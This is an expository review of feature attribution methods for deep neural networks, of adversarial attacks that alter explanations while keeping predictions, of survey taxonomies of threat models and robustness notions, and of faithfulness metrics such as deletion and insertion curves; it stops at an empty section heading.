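# Attacks and defences on explanations of deep neural networks, and the metrics that judge explanation quality

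## What a feature attribution is and how an attack can change it

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one per part of an input, measuring how much each part contributed to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. These parts, called features, are pixels in an image, words in a text, or columns such as income or age in a row of a table. Most work on attributions concerns deep neural networks. These models pass an input through many layers of arithmetic whose weights come from training, and nobody can tell from the weights alone why a model classified a given scan as "malignant". A saliency map shows the scores for an image as a second image, in which the highest-scoring pixels are brightest.

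People want these scores so they can act on them. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, imagine a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. They show, on ordinary photographs, that a change too small to see can shift the map to different parts of the picture while the network's label stays the same. How this can happen depends on what the scores mean, and researchers have given several conflicting definitions.

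### The setting

A network's score for one class is a function $f(x)$ of an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features. An image classifier computes one such score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. An explanation function $g$ takes the same input and returns $d$ numbers, $g(x) = (g_1(x), \dots, g_d(x))$. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) uses a similarly broad definition, in which an attribution method is any mapping from an input and a model to a vector of $d$ scores. The definition does not require the scores to be right, and Taimeskhanov and Garreau note that researchers have not agreed on what a "correct" explanation would be.

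All the methods below are local and post-hoc, as *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) uses those terms. Local methods explain one decision rather than the model's behaviour as a whole. Post-hoc methods explain a model that has already been trained, which differs from building a model that a person can read directly, such as a small decision tree.

### How the main methods compute their scores

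The oldest of these methods for deep networks is the gradient. In a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$, the size of each weight tells you how much its feature matters. A deep network is not linear, but near any particular input a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore scored each pixel by

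$$g_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

taking the largest value over the colour channels. A high score marks a pixel that needs only a small change to move the class score a lot. One backward pass through the network yields the whole map. The maps tend to look noisy, and SmoothGrad, which averages them over noisy copies of the input, is a common remedy.

Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the signed derivative of the output with respect to that feature: $g_i(x) = x_i \, \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

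Both methods look only at the slope at $x$, and the slope can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, so the feature plainly matters. But the function goes flat at $x = 1$, and at $x = 2$ the gradient is zero. Their repair, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for absent features. For images they suggest an all-black picture. The method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

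$$g_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In practice 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral. The scores then satisfy completeness, meaning that they sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced for image classifiers, works backwards through the layers. It begins with the class score as the "relevance" of the output neuron and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats until it reaches the pixels. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight from it to neuron $j$ in the next layer, one common rule is

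$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\epsilon + \sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}} R_j,$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction from blowing up. Apart from what $\epsilon$ absorbs, the aim is to conserve the total from layer to layer. This looks like a different idea from gradients, but it is closer than it looks. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that for networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, and with bias terms counted in the denominator, the rule becomes gradient times input as $\epsilon$ goes to zero.

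Grad-CAM works at a coarser scale. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer of an image network, which holds a stack of small grids, or feature maps, $A^k$, each responding to some visual pattern. They average the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, then add the grids up with those weights and keep the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

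with $Z$ the number of cells in a grid. For the networks they used, the result is a 14 by 14 heat map, which one can stretch to the size of the image. It can separate the cat from the dog in a photograph that contains both. It cannot show which stripes on the cat mattered.

LIME needs no gradients and treats the network as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut an image into patches of similar pixels, grey out random subsets of the patches, and record the network's output on each altered copy. They then fit a simple linear model $h$ to those outputs. If the binary vector $m$ lists which patches remain and $x_m$ is the matching altered image, LIME looks for the $h$ that minimises

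$$\sum_m \pi_x(x_m)\,\big(f(x_m) - h(m)\big)^2 + \Omega(h).$$

The weight $\pi_x$ shrinks with distance from the original image, so nearby copies count for more, and $\Omega$ penalises explanations that use too many patches. The coefficients of $h$ are the scores. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different scores for the same image. The method was also slow, taking about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image network in 2016.

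SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose features arrive one at a time, in random order, and each receives credit for the change in the output when it arrives. Its score is the average credit over all orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write this as

$$g_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

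where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. They prove that, once one has settled how to represent missing features, no other additive scoring satisfies three conditions: the scores must add up to the output (together with a constant for the output when no feature is known), missing features must get zero, and a feature's score must not fall when its contribution rises. The exact sum runs over every subset of features, far too many for an image, so practical versions sample. Their Kernel SHAP does it with a regression like LIME's but with different weights.

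### One function, several answers

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ is simple enough to explain by hand. We use the input $(2, 3)$, where the output is 6, and the baseline $(0, 0)$.

The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, so the gradient is $(3, 2)$. Gradient times input gives $(2 \times 3,\ 3 \times 2) = (6, 6)$. For integrated gradients, the point on the line at position $\alpha$ is $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The first score is $2\int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 3$ and the second is $3\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3$, so the attribution is $(3, 3)$. The scores from the three methods sum to 5, 12 and 6 respectively, and only the integrated gradients sum equals the output.

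None of these results is a mistake. The gradient ranks $x_1$ first because one more unit of $x_1$ adds 3 to the output, while one more unit of $x_2$ adds 2. Gradient times input credits each feature with the whole 6 because setting either to zero would lose all of it. Integrated gradients splits the joint effect evenly, and so does SHAP if zero stands for a missing feature. In SHAP, whichever feature is added second gets the 6, and averaging the two orders gives $(3, 3)$ again. The two methods don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the minimum of two features at input $(1, 3)$, again with a zero baseline, where integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature and the Shapley rule gives each feature half.

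The baseline matters as much as the method. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make this point with the same product function in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. With the numbers above, moving the baseline from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$ leaves the model and its output unchanged but changes the integrated gradients from $(3, 3)$ to $(0, 6)$, because only $x_2$ now differs between baseline and input.

The methods differ here because of curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that any method meeting completeness and a few other standard conditions gives an attribution equal to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder whose bound grows with the curvature of $f$. This remainder is zero for a linear model, but deep networks are far from linear.

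### When the prediction stays and the explanation moves

Research on attacks against neural networks began with attacks on their predictions. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network makes a wrong prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first demonstration, in 2013. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, followed a year later. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the image, then changes every pixel by a small fixed amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. The gradient used to produce a saliency map is closely related to the one used in this attack.

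An attack on an explanation reverses what moves and what stays put. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(g(x),\, g(x + \delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and the same predicted class},$$

where $D$ measures how different two explanations are, and the first condition says that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. This is the formulation of Ghorbani and colleagues. They warn that such attacks may be especially hard to detect, since the label has not changed. (Other attackers keep the explanation and change the prediction, or tamper with the model or its training data.)

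A small change to the input can reorder the product function's gradient attributions without changing its output. At $(2.4, 2.5)$ the output is 6 and the gradient is $(2.5, 2.4)$, so $x_1$ ranks first. Moving each feature by 0.1, to $(2.5, 2.4)$, keeps the output at 6 but changes the gradient to $(2.4, 2.5)$, so $x_2$ ranks first. Integrated gradients gives $(3, 3)$ at both points, but it isn't stable in general, because Ghorbani and colleagues also changed integrated-gradients maps on real photographs.

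Explanations can change even without an attacker. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) reports an experiment that added random noise to images of handwritten digits. The network's confidence in the digit barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, with LIME's among the most variable.

*On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models* (Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples using chest X-rays. In the first, a network correctly detects lung cancer, and the saliency map marks relevant areas of the scan. After someone adds visible watermarks, the network still detects the cancer, but the map highlights the watermarks. In the second, a network detects COVID-19, and a perturbation that no human could see distorts the map without changing the diagnosis. A physician who checked only the diagnosis would notice nothing wrong in either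 case. One who relied on the map to understand the disease would look in the wrong place, which Jyoti and colleagues say could be life-threatening. The examples are illustrations and don't show how often physicians would be misled.

They describe both maps as "not robust", but the two cases seem different. In the watermark case, they also conclude that the network uses the watermarks to decide. If so, the second map is an accurate report of a bad model, and a map that stayed on the lungs would have been misleading.

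### Faithful, stable, convincing

An explanation is faithful if its scores reflect what the model's output depends on. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for this at least locally, for inputs near the one being explained. An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly. Whether a person finds it convincing depends a good deal on the person. Evidence for one of these properties is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

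In practice, an attribution can be faithful to the model, plausible to a reader or stable without being all three. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME attributed a prediction to words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". These words are not a convincing reason for the label, but the attribution was apparently right about the model, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A method that always highlights the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable, and it would often look sensible because photographers tend to centre their subjects, but it would contain no information about the network. By contrast, the gradient of the product function is exactly correct at both points, but its ranking of the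 features flips between them.

Human judgement is therefore a weak test of faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a butterfly photograph where their method also scored pixels on the leaf. Someone grading the map against a box drawn around the butterfly would mark those pixels as errors, but the leaf may well have helped the network. Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness to the model separately from their studies of whether people trusted the right network.

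Stability needs more care than it usually gets, because a map should sometimes change. Nielsen and colleagues ask that a map stay the same under small changes that don't affect the decision, and that it change noticeably when an attack changes the decision. That is a reasonable first rule, but it doesn't settle the case of the watermarked X-ray, where the map changed although the decision didn't, and the new map may have been correct. Comparing the two maps can't show whether it was, so one has to find out what the network was relying on before and after the image changed.

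## How the surveys classify attacks and define robustness

A robustness test for an attribution has to specify what the attribution must withstand. A saliency map that barely changes under random noise may change a great deal when an attacker chooses the noise, and a test with altered images is of little use to a buyer if the model's supplier is the one trying to hide something. In security research, a threat model is a statement of what an attacker knows, what they may change and by how much. Several surveys have tried to classify the threat models for explanations. They mostly agree on which attacks exist but much less on what to call them.

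### What each survey covers

*A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) is written with finance in mind. It covers feature attributions and counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to be different for the model to decide otherwise, such as an income 10,000 higher to get a loan. It divides the field by what changes: the input, the model, or the hyperparameters, which are the settings of the explanation method (the number of altered copies in LIME, say, or the baseline in integrated gradients). These changes can happen without an attacker, as when a bank retrains its model and an applicant who has raised their income as advised may then find that the advice no longer holds. For changed inputs and models, the survey covers only cases where predictions or accuracy stay roughly the same, and it includes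 little about what an attacker knows.

Jyoti and colleagues consider only deep networks, but cover images, text and tables, along with metrics and defences. They classify attacks by their effect on the prediction and the explanation, then by whether the attacker uses the model's inner workings. They focus mostly on attacks that leave the prediction unchanged. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) reviews more than 50 papers and describes ten kinds of attack in one notation, grouped by whether the data, the model or the explanation changes. It includes attacks on fairness metrics, which auditors use to check whether a model treats groups of people alike. It leaves out a large body of work that evaluates explanations without an adversary.

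*SoK* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024; short for "systematisation of knowledge") defines its terms more carefully than the other surveys. It covers post-hoc explanations of single inputs, separates what the attacker can change from what the attacker wants, and uses both to define formal notions of robustness. These notions don't consider whether the explanation method was good before the attack, so a method that always highlights the centre of the picture would satisfy all of them.

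Two later reviews address attacks indirectly. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) reviews ways to evaluate explanations and lists resistance to altered inputs as one metric among many, under "continuity", meaning stability. Sarpong and Commey classify attribution methods rather than attacks. They trace both manipulation and disagreement between methods to choices that users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, which reference to compare with, which path to integrate along, which altered inputs count as nearby, and which quantity to pass back through the layers. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

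That overlaps with the hyperparameters Mishra and colleagues discuss. As the product example showed, changing the baseline alone can change an attribution, so someone could choose a baseline to get the answer they wanted.

### What the attacker may change

When an attacker can change only the input, the usual limit is on the size of the change. The changed input $\tilde{x}$ must satisfy $d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \delta$, where $d$ is normally a norm of the difference and $\delta$ is the perturbation budget. Noppel and Wressnegger list other common limits. The attacker may control only some features, such as a square patch of an image, or may have to find one change that works on every input. Because these limits allow quite different attacks, a guarantee against changing every pixel by a little does not cover a watermark on an X-ray, which changes a few pixels by a lot.

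An attacker who can change the model has far more freedom, but the altered model has to pass testing. Noppel and Wressnegger define this requirement in two ways. Under the weaker condition, the altered model's accuracy on test data may fall only slightly below that of an honestly trained model. Under the stronger one, the two models must give the same prediction, right or wrong, on nearly every input. If both models are right on 90% of inputs but make their mistakes on different ones, the altered model meets the weaker condition but fails the stronger one, because the two models disagree on 20% of inputs.

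An attacker can also change the model by tampering with its training data. Baniecki and Biecek distinguish this from tampering with the data used to compute the explanation, which leaves the model unchanged. SHAP, for example, uses sample inputs to stand in for missing features, so a biased sample shifts its scores.

The strongest attacker that Noppel and Wressnegger consider controls the whole system, including which explanation the user sees. This attacker can show predictions from a biased model alongside explanations from an innocent-looking substitute. The predictions match the original model's perfectly because they come from it. No perturbation budget applies to this attack, and proving that an explanation function is stable gives no protection if the attacker can replace the function.

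### What the attacker keeps

An attacker may try to change or preserve the prediction, and likewise the explanation. Preserving both is not an attack, and Jyoti and colleagues describe it as the goal of defences. The remaining types are prediction-preserving attacks, explanation-preserving attacks, and attacks that change both, which Noppel and Wressnegger call dual. They separate these from ordinary adversarial examples, in which the attacker ignores the explanation. Jyoti and colleagues define an adversarial attack only by the changed prediction but list it as changing both, although their definition does not require the explanation to change.

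The table lines up the terms. A dash means that the survey has no separate class for the case.

| What happens | Mishra and colleagues | Jyoti and colleagues | Baniecki and Biecek | Noppel and Wressnegger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed input, same prediction, different explanation | Robustness to input perturbations | Attributional attack | Adversarial example | Prediction-preserving input manipulation |
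| Changed input, different prediction, same explanation | – | Trust attack | – | Explanation-preserving input manipulation |
| Changed input, prediction and explanation both different | – | Adversarial attack | – | Dual input manipulation |
| Changed model, similar predictions, different explanations | Robustness to model changes | Attack on feature space, or model-agnostic attack | Model manipulation, or adversarial model | Prediction-preserving model manipulation |
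| Changed model that misbehaves when the input contains a trigger | – | – | Backdoor attack: fooling, red-herring or full disguise | Input and model manipulation: prediction-preserving, dual or explanation-preserving |
| Same model, misleading explanation in place of an honest one | – | Attack on trust | Trust manipulation | Prediction-preserving system manipulation |
| Different settings of the explanation method | Robustness to hyperparameter selection | – | – | – |

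The surveys differ most in how they use the word "trust". Jyoti and colleagues formally define a trust attack as one that changes the prediction but keeps the explanation, so that the user continues to trust a model that is wrong. Baniecki and Biecek define trust manipulation as replacing the explanation while leaving the model unchanged. Yet both surveys cite the same example, by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who produced explanations for a model that relied on features its users considered unacceptable. The explanations closely matched the model's predictions but mentioned only acceptable features. This example fits Baniecki and Biecek's definition but fits Jyoti and colleagues' definition poorly, because no prediction changes. Noppel and Wressnegger instead classify the same work as an attack on the whole system.

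*Unifying VXAI* uses another confusing term, "prediction manipulation", for cases where the prediction changes but the explanation does not. It is safer to ignore the labels and describe each attack by what changed and what stayed the same.

*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) also considers a person who sees the input, the prediction and the explanation, and who may be wrong too. This brings in attacks that a scheme based on the model alone would miss. For example, if a doctor has misread a scan that the model classifies correctly, an attacker could alter the scan so that the model's prediction matches the doctor's mistake.

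Vadillo and colleagues also consider which attacks could go unnoticed. When nobody has time to check, as in a self-driving car, the attacker needs only a wrong output and can ignore the explanation. A user with no expertise will accept almost any combination of class and explanation. An expert would spot a plainly wrong combination, so the attacker has to rely on ambiguity. For instance, in a photograph of two objects, the model might name the minor one and the map might highlight it. Their argument is not based on experiments, but it suggests that the same change to a map could be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

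### What the attacker aims for and knows

An untargeted attacker tries to make the explanation as different as possible from the original, often by pushing the top-scoring features out of the top $k$. A targeted attacker tries to minimise $D(g(\tilde{x}), r)$, the distance between the new explanation and a chosen map $r$. Noppel and Wressnegger add a semi-targeted kind, in which $r$ depends on the original explanation. For example, $r$ might be the original map with high and low scores swapped, or with the tampered region hidden. This differs from a targeted attack only when one attack must work on many images.

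Some target explanations cannot be produced. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that a map of zeros may be impossible. For integrated gradients, for example, completeness rules it out unless the input and the baseline give the same output. They recommend using the unmanipulated explanation of another real image as the target, because at least one input is known to produce it. A failed targeted attack is weak evidence of robustness, since the target may have been a poor choice and an untargeted attack might still succeed.

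The surveys are least clear about what the attacker knows. In Noppel and Wressnegger's survey, an attacker may know the inputs, the architecture, the weights, and the explanation method with its settings. Their summary of attacks uses "white-box" to describe the explanation method, not an attacker who knows all this, as one would expect. The gradient is white-box because computing it requires the weights, and LIME is black-box.

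Jyoti and colleagues divide attacks into model-specific and model-agnostic, which confuses the range of models an attack works on with what the attacker knows about the model. For example, they classify an attack on LIME and SHAP as model-agnostic even though the attacker builds the model and so knows it fully. Baniecki and Biecek observe that most attacks assume the model is a neural network, often so that the attacker can use its gradients. A few attackers only query the model and improve their altered images by trial and error.

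With these choices made, a requirement for the chest X-ray might read as follows, using invented numbers. An outsider knows the weights and the explanation method, and may change each pixel by up to 1% of its range. The diagnosis must stay the same. No such change may push more than half of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels out of the top 1,000. A tester could check a system against this requirement.

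### From threat model to robustness notion

Noppel and Wressnegger express such requirements as formulas. Each notion of robustness pairs restrictions, which select the inputs to compare, with a constraint on their explanations. A system is robust around $x$ if every $\tilde{x}$ that meets the restrictions also meets the constraint. It is robust in general if this holds around every $x$.

They use two restrictions, separately, together or not at all. The inputs may have to be nearby, $d(x, \tilde{x}) \le \delta$, or they may have to receive the same predicted class. The reason for the class restriction is that a map for "cat" answers a different question from a map for "dog", so it ought to be free to differ. The constraint is one of three, with explanations scaled so that only the relative sizes of the scores count:

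- identical explanations: $g(x) = g(\tilde{x})$
- similar explanations: $D(g(x), g(\tilde{x})) \le \eta$ for a fixed limit $\eta$
- Lipschitz continuity: $D(g(x), g(\tilde{x})) \le K\, d(x, \tilde{x})$ for a fixed constant $K$

Combining four sets of restrictions with three constraints gives twelve notions of robustness, which form a hierarchy. Adding a restriction weakens a notion because fewer pairs of inputs have to satisfy the constraint. Identical explanations also satisfy both the similarity constraint and the Lipschitz constraint for any $K$. Some of the twelve notions are too strict to be useful. For example, if all inputs had to have similar explanations, the explanations would convey almost no information.

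The link between the Lipschitz and similarity constraints takes one line to prove. Suppose the Lipschitz constraint holds for all inputs within $\delta$ of $x$. Then for any such $\tilde{x}$,

$$D(g(x), g(\tilde{x})) \le K\, d(x, \tilde{x}) \le K\delta,$$

where the left-hand inequality is the constraint and the right-hand one is the restriction. The explanations are therefore similar with any limit $\eta \ge K\delta$. (In the statement of their lemma, Noppel and Wressnegger print this last inequality the other way round, but their proof needs it as given here.)

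The converse fails for the network $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, explained by its signed gradient. The gradient is $(1, 0)$ where $x_2$ is negative and $(1, 0.1)$ where it is positive, so two explanations never differ by more than 0.1, and the similarity constraint holds everywhere with $\eta = 0.1$. For a small positive $t$, the inputs $(1, -t)$ and $(1, t)$ are $2t$ apart and their explanations differ by 0.1, so a Lipschitz constant would have to be at least $0.1/(2t)$. This bound is 50 for $t = 0.001$ and 50,000 for $t = 0.000001$, and no fixed $K$ is large enough for every $t$. Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because the two gradients point in different directions.

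A Lipschitz constant can also be correct but too large to be useful. Changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour image by 8/255 of its range moves the image by about 12 in the Euclidean norm. With $K = 1$, the bound allows the two explanations to be about 12 apart, but explanations scaled to length 1 can never be more than 2 apart. $K$ would have to be below about 0.16 to rule anything out.

It also matters whether a constraint applies around one input or around all inputs. If the Lipschitz constraint holds for all nearby pairs, it holds for distant pairs as well, because the straight line between two inputs can be divided into steps shorter than $\delta$, and the changes over those steps add up to at most $K$ times the whole distance. Similarity gives no such result, because every step may add another $\eta$, however short it is. If nearby inputs always had identical explanations, the same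 division into steps would show that all inputs have the same explanation. A guarantee of identical explanations therefore makes sense only around particular inputs, which is how researchers who certify gradients use it.

It is hard to get from robustness on particular inputs to a general guarantee, because the safe radius varies from input to input. Noppel and Wressnegger show that there may be no single positive radius that works for all inputs, and good results on a thousand test images don't establish that one exists.

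### One name for several notions

Researchers often call their goal attributional robustness, but Noppel and Wressnegger found that they define the term differently. Wang and colleagues define it as Lipschitz continuity, either near an input or everywhere. Ivankay and colleagues and Sarkar and colleagues use it to mean that nearby inputs of the same class have similar explanations. Levine and colleagues prove a guarantee for nearby inputs regardless of class, but do not name the property.

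With a limit of 0.1, the gradient of the small network above is attributionally robust in the sense of Ivankay and colleagues, but near $x_2 = 0$ it is not robust in the sense of Wang and colleagues for any constant. Two papers using these different definitions could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same network.

The choice of $D$ also differs. Many authors compare only the ranking of features, for example by top-$k$ intersection. Two maps with different scores can share their top $k$ features, so a distance of zero doesn't mean that the maps are identical, and proofs that add up distances may not carry over.

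### Guarding against one attacker can help another

The strictest workable notion of robustness does not suit every attack. An attacker may want to change the diagnosis while keeping the old map as cover. A defence that gives nearby inputs similar maps, whatever their class, helps this attacker keep the map unchanged.

Noppel and Wressnegger even argue that meeting any of their notions helps such an attacker. That seems too strong for the notions with the same-class restriction, which put no condition on the map once the class has changed. Those notions merely fail to protect against this attack and dual attacks.

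The defender could also require the map to change noticeably whenever the class does, much as Nielsen and colleagues recommend. This would expose an attacker who changes the class but keeps the old map. However, it would also help an untargeted dual attacker, who wants the map to change. Noppel and Wressnegger leave open how far the requirements for different attackers conflict. Until that is settled, it makes sense to identify the likely attacker before choosing a notion of robustness.

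### Open problems in 2022

Jyoti and colleagues end their survey with problems that the field had yet to solve:

- Explain in theory why smoothing, as in SmoothGrad, does well on so many metrics.
- Find metrics that don't punish a map for shifting by one pixel, and metrics that can serve as certificates.
- Help practitioners choose among the many metrics for a given application.
- Develop attacks beyond that of Ghorbani and colleagues, which nearly everyone used as the benchmark.
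- Find out whether defences carry over to other networks, such as transformers, and to text, tables, time series and mixed data.
- Tell whether the input, the network or the attribution method is to blame when an explanation is unstable.
- Settle whether training a network to resist attacks on its predictions also makes its explanations robust, and whether the reverse holds.
- Test models against explanation-preserving attacks as well as prediction-preserving ones.
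- Study the robustness of models that are interpretable by design.
- Put the whole subject on a firmer theoretical footing.

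## Measuring how faithfully an explanation reflects the model

An explanation can withstand every attack and still be wrong about the network, as with a map that always highlights the centre of the picture. Faithfulness therefore needs separate tests, which must be indirect because nobody knows the correct scores for a deep network. Some tests check whether a method meets general conditions, called axioms. Others change the input or the network and observe the effect on the output or the explanation.

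The function $f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1x_2 + x_3$ is enough to show how most of these tests work and where they go wrong. We use the input $(2, 3, 1)$ and a baseline of zero. The output is 7 and the gradient is $(3, 2, 1)$. Integrated gradients gives $(3, 3, 1)$, and gradient times input gives $(6, 6, 1)$.

### Axioms

Integrated gradients meets the completeness axiom here, since its scores sum to the output, $3 + 3 + 1 = 7$, while the gradient-times-input scores sum to 13. Sundararajan and colleagues treat two other axioms as fundamental:

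- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Completeness implies this, because the one feature then has to account for the whole difference. A companion condition gives a zero score to any feature that the function ignores.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions, however different their weights are.

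The gradient fails sensitivity wherever the function goes flat, but it meets implementation invariance because a derivative depends only on the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SmoothGrad and SHAP as meeting it too. LRP in general does not. It replaces derivatives with ratios of finite differences, and the chain rule, which combines derivatives across layers, doesn't hold for such ratios. (In the special case where LRP reduces to gradient times input, it does meet the axiom.)

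Kindermans and colleagues added input invariance, which Jyoti and colleagues describe as an extension of the same principle. If a constant is added to every input and a second network subtracts it again, the two networks produce the same outputs, so the shift should not affect the attribution. Shifting every feature of the example by 1 gives the function $(z_1 - 1)(z_2 - 1) + (z_3 - 1)$ at $(3, 4, 2)$, where the output is still 7. The gradient is unchanged, but gradient times input changes from $(6, 6, 1)$ to $(9, 8, 2)$. With the baseline left at zero, integrated gradients changes from $(3, 3, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 2)$, which still sums to 7. Shifting the baseline to $(1, 1, 1)$ along with the data restores $(3, 3, 1)$, so whether integrated gradients passes the test depends on how the user sets the baseline.

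Axioms can rule a method out, but they don't rank the methods that remain, because, as Jyoti and colleagues point out, a method either satisfies an axiom or doesn't. Many methods can satisfy the same axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues show that adding up gradients along any path from the baseline to the input satisfies completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance, provided no feature reverses direction. In the example, a path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives $(0, 6, 1)$, while raising $x_2$ first gives $(6, 0, 1)$. To single out the straight line, they add the condition that interchangeable features with equal values must get equal scores. Even then, averaging over several paths yields other methods that meet this condition, including the Shapley value, and they call the choice "somewhat subjective".

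Not every axiom suits every method. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, observe that the gradient was never meant to divide the output among the input features, so it is odd to fault it for not doing so. Jyoti and colleagues also list Honegger's separability axiom, which forbids two different inputs from having the same explanation. A linear model's gradient violates this axiom because it is the same at every input, yet it describes the model exactly.

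### Deletion and insertion curves

A metric gives a number instead of a verdict. *RISE* (2018) introduced two that are now in wide use. For deletion, one removes pixels in order, highest score first, and records the network's probability for the predicted class after each step. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its $k$ highest-scored pixels, the deletion score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(k)}\big),$$

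the area under the probability curve. A low score is good, because removing the pixels that matter should make the probability collapse quickly. Insertion runs the other way: one starts from an empty canvas and adds pixels in the same order, and a high score is good.

Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, and the replacement can itself affect the prediction. *RISE* gives the example of an oval region on a plain canvas, which a classifier may mistake for a balloon. For insertion, it therefore starts from a blurred copy of the image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion, it sets the removed pixels to a constant value instead, because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

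RISE is also an explanation method. It runs the network on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image and averages the masks, weighting each by the resulting class probability. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion with ResNet-50, a standard network. LIME scored 0.122 and 0.694, and Grad-CAM 0.123 and 0.677. RISE builds its scores from masked images, so it ought to do well on metrics that mask images, and these results are only modest evidence that it is more faithful in general.

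Deletion and insertion often rank explanation methods differently. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 0.50, but its deletion score of 0.044 was worse than the 0.014 of LRP, which tied for first. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), such differences arise because sharp maps do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion by introducing more secondary information early. The paper favours deletion because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from a black canvas, which is far from the real image.

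Interactions between features can also make the deletion and insertion metrics disagree. In the three-feature function, removing $x_1$ makes the product zero and cuts the output from 7 to 1. After that, $x_2$ has no effect, so the best deletion order removes $x_3$ next, giving outputs of 7, 1, 0, 0 instead of 7, 1, 1, 0. For insertion, $x_1$ adds nothing until $x_2$ is present, so the best order is $x_1, x_2, x_3$, with outputs 0, 0, 6, 7. No ranking of the three features is best on both metrics.

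Both curves depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. Integrated gradients and gradient times input rank these features the same way, so their curves are identical, although one method gives $x_1$ twice the score that the other does.

A more serious weakness is that the output can fall for reasons unrelated to the importance of the masked pixels. Wang and Wang masked pixels of ImageNet photographs in the order given by Grad-CAM and then in random order, and the network's accuracy fell faster with the random order. By this measure, random scores are the better explanation. Scattered holes probably damage textures across the picture, whereas Grad-CAM's order clears one region at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned that scores may drop simply because the network never saw such images in training. Two attempted remedies are retraining the network on altered images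 and filling the gaps with realistic content.

### Comparing scores with changes in the output

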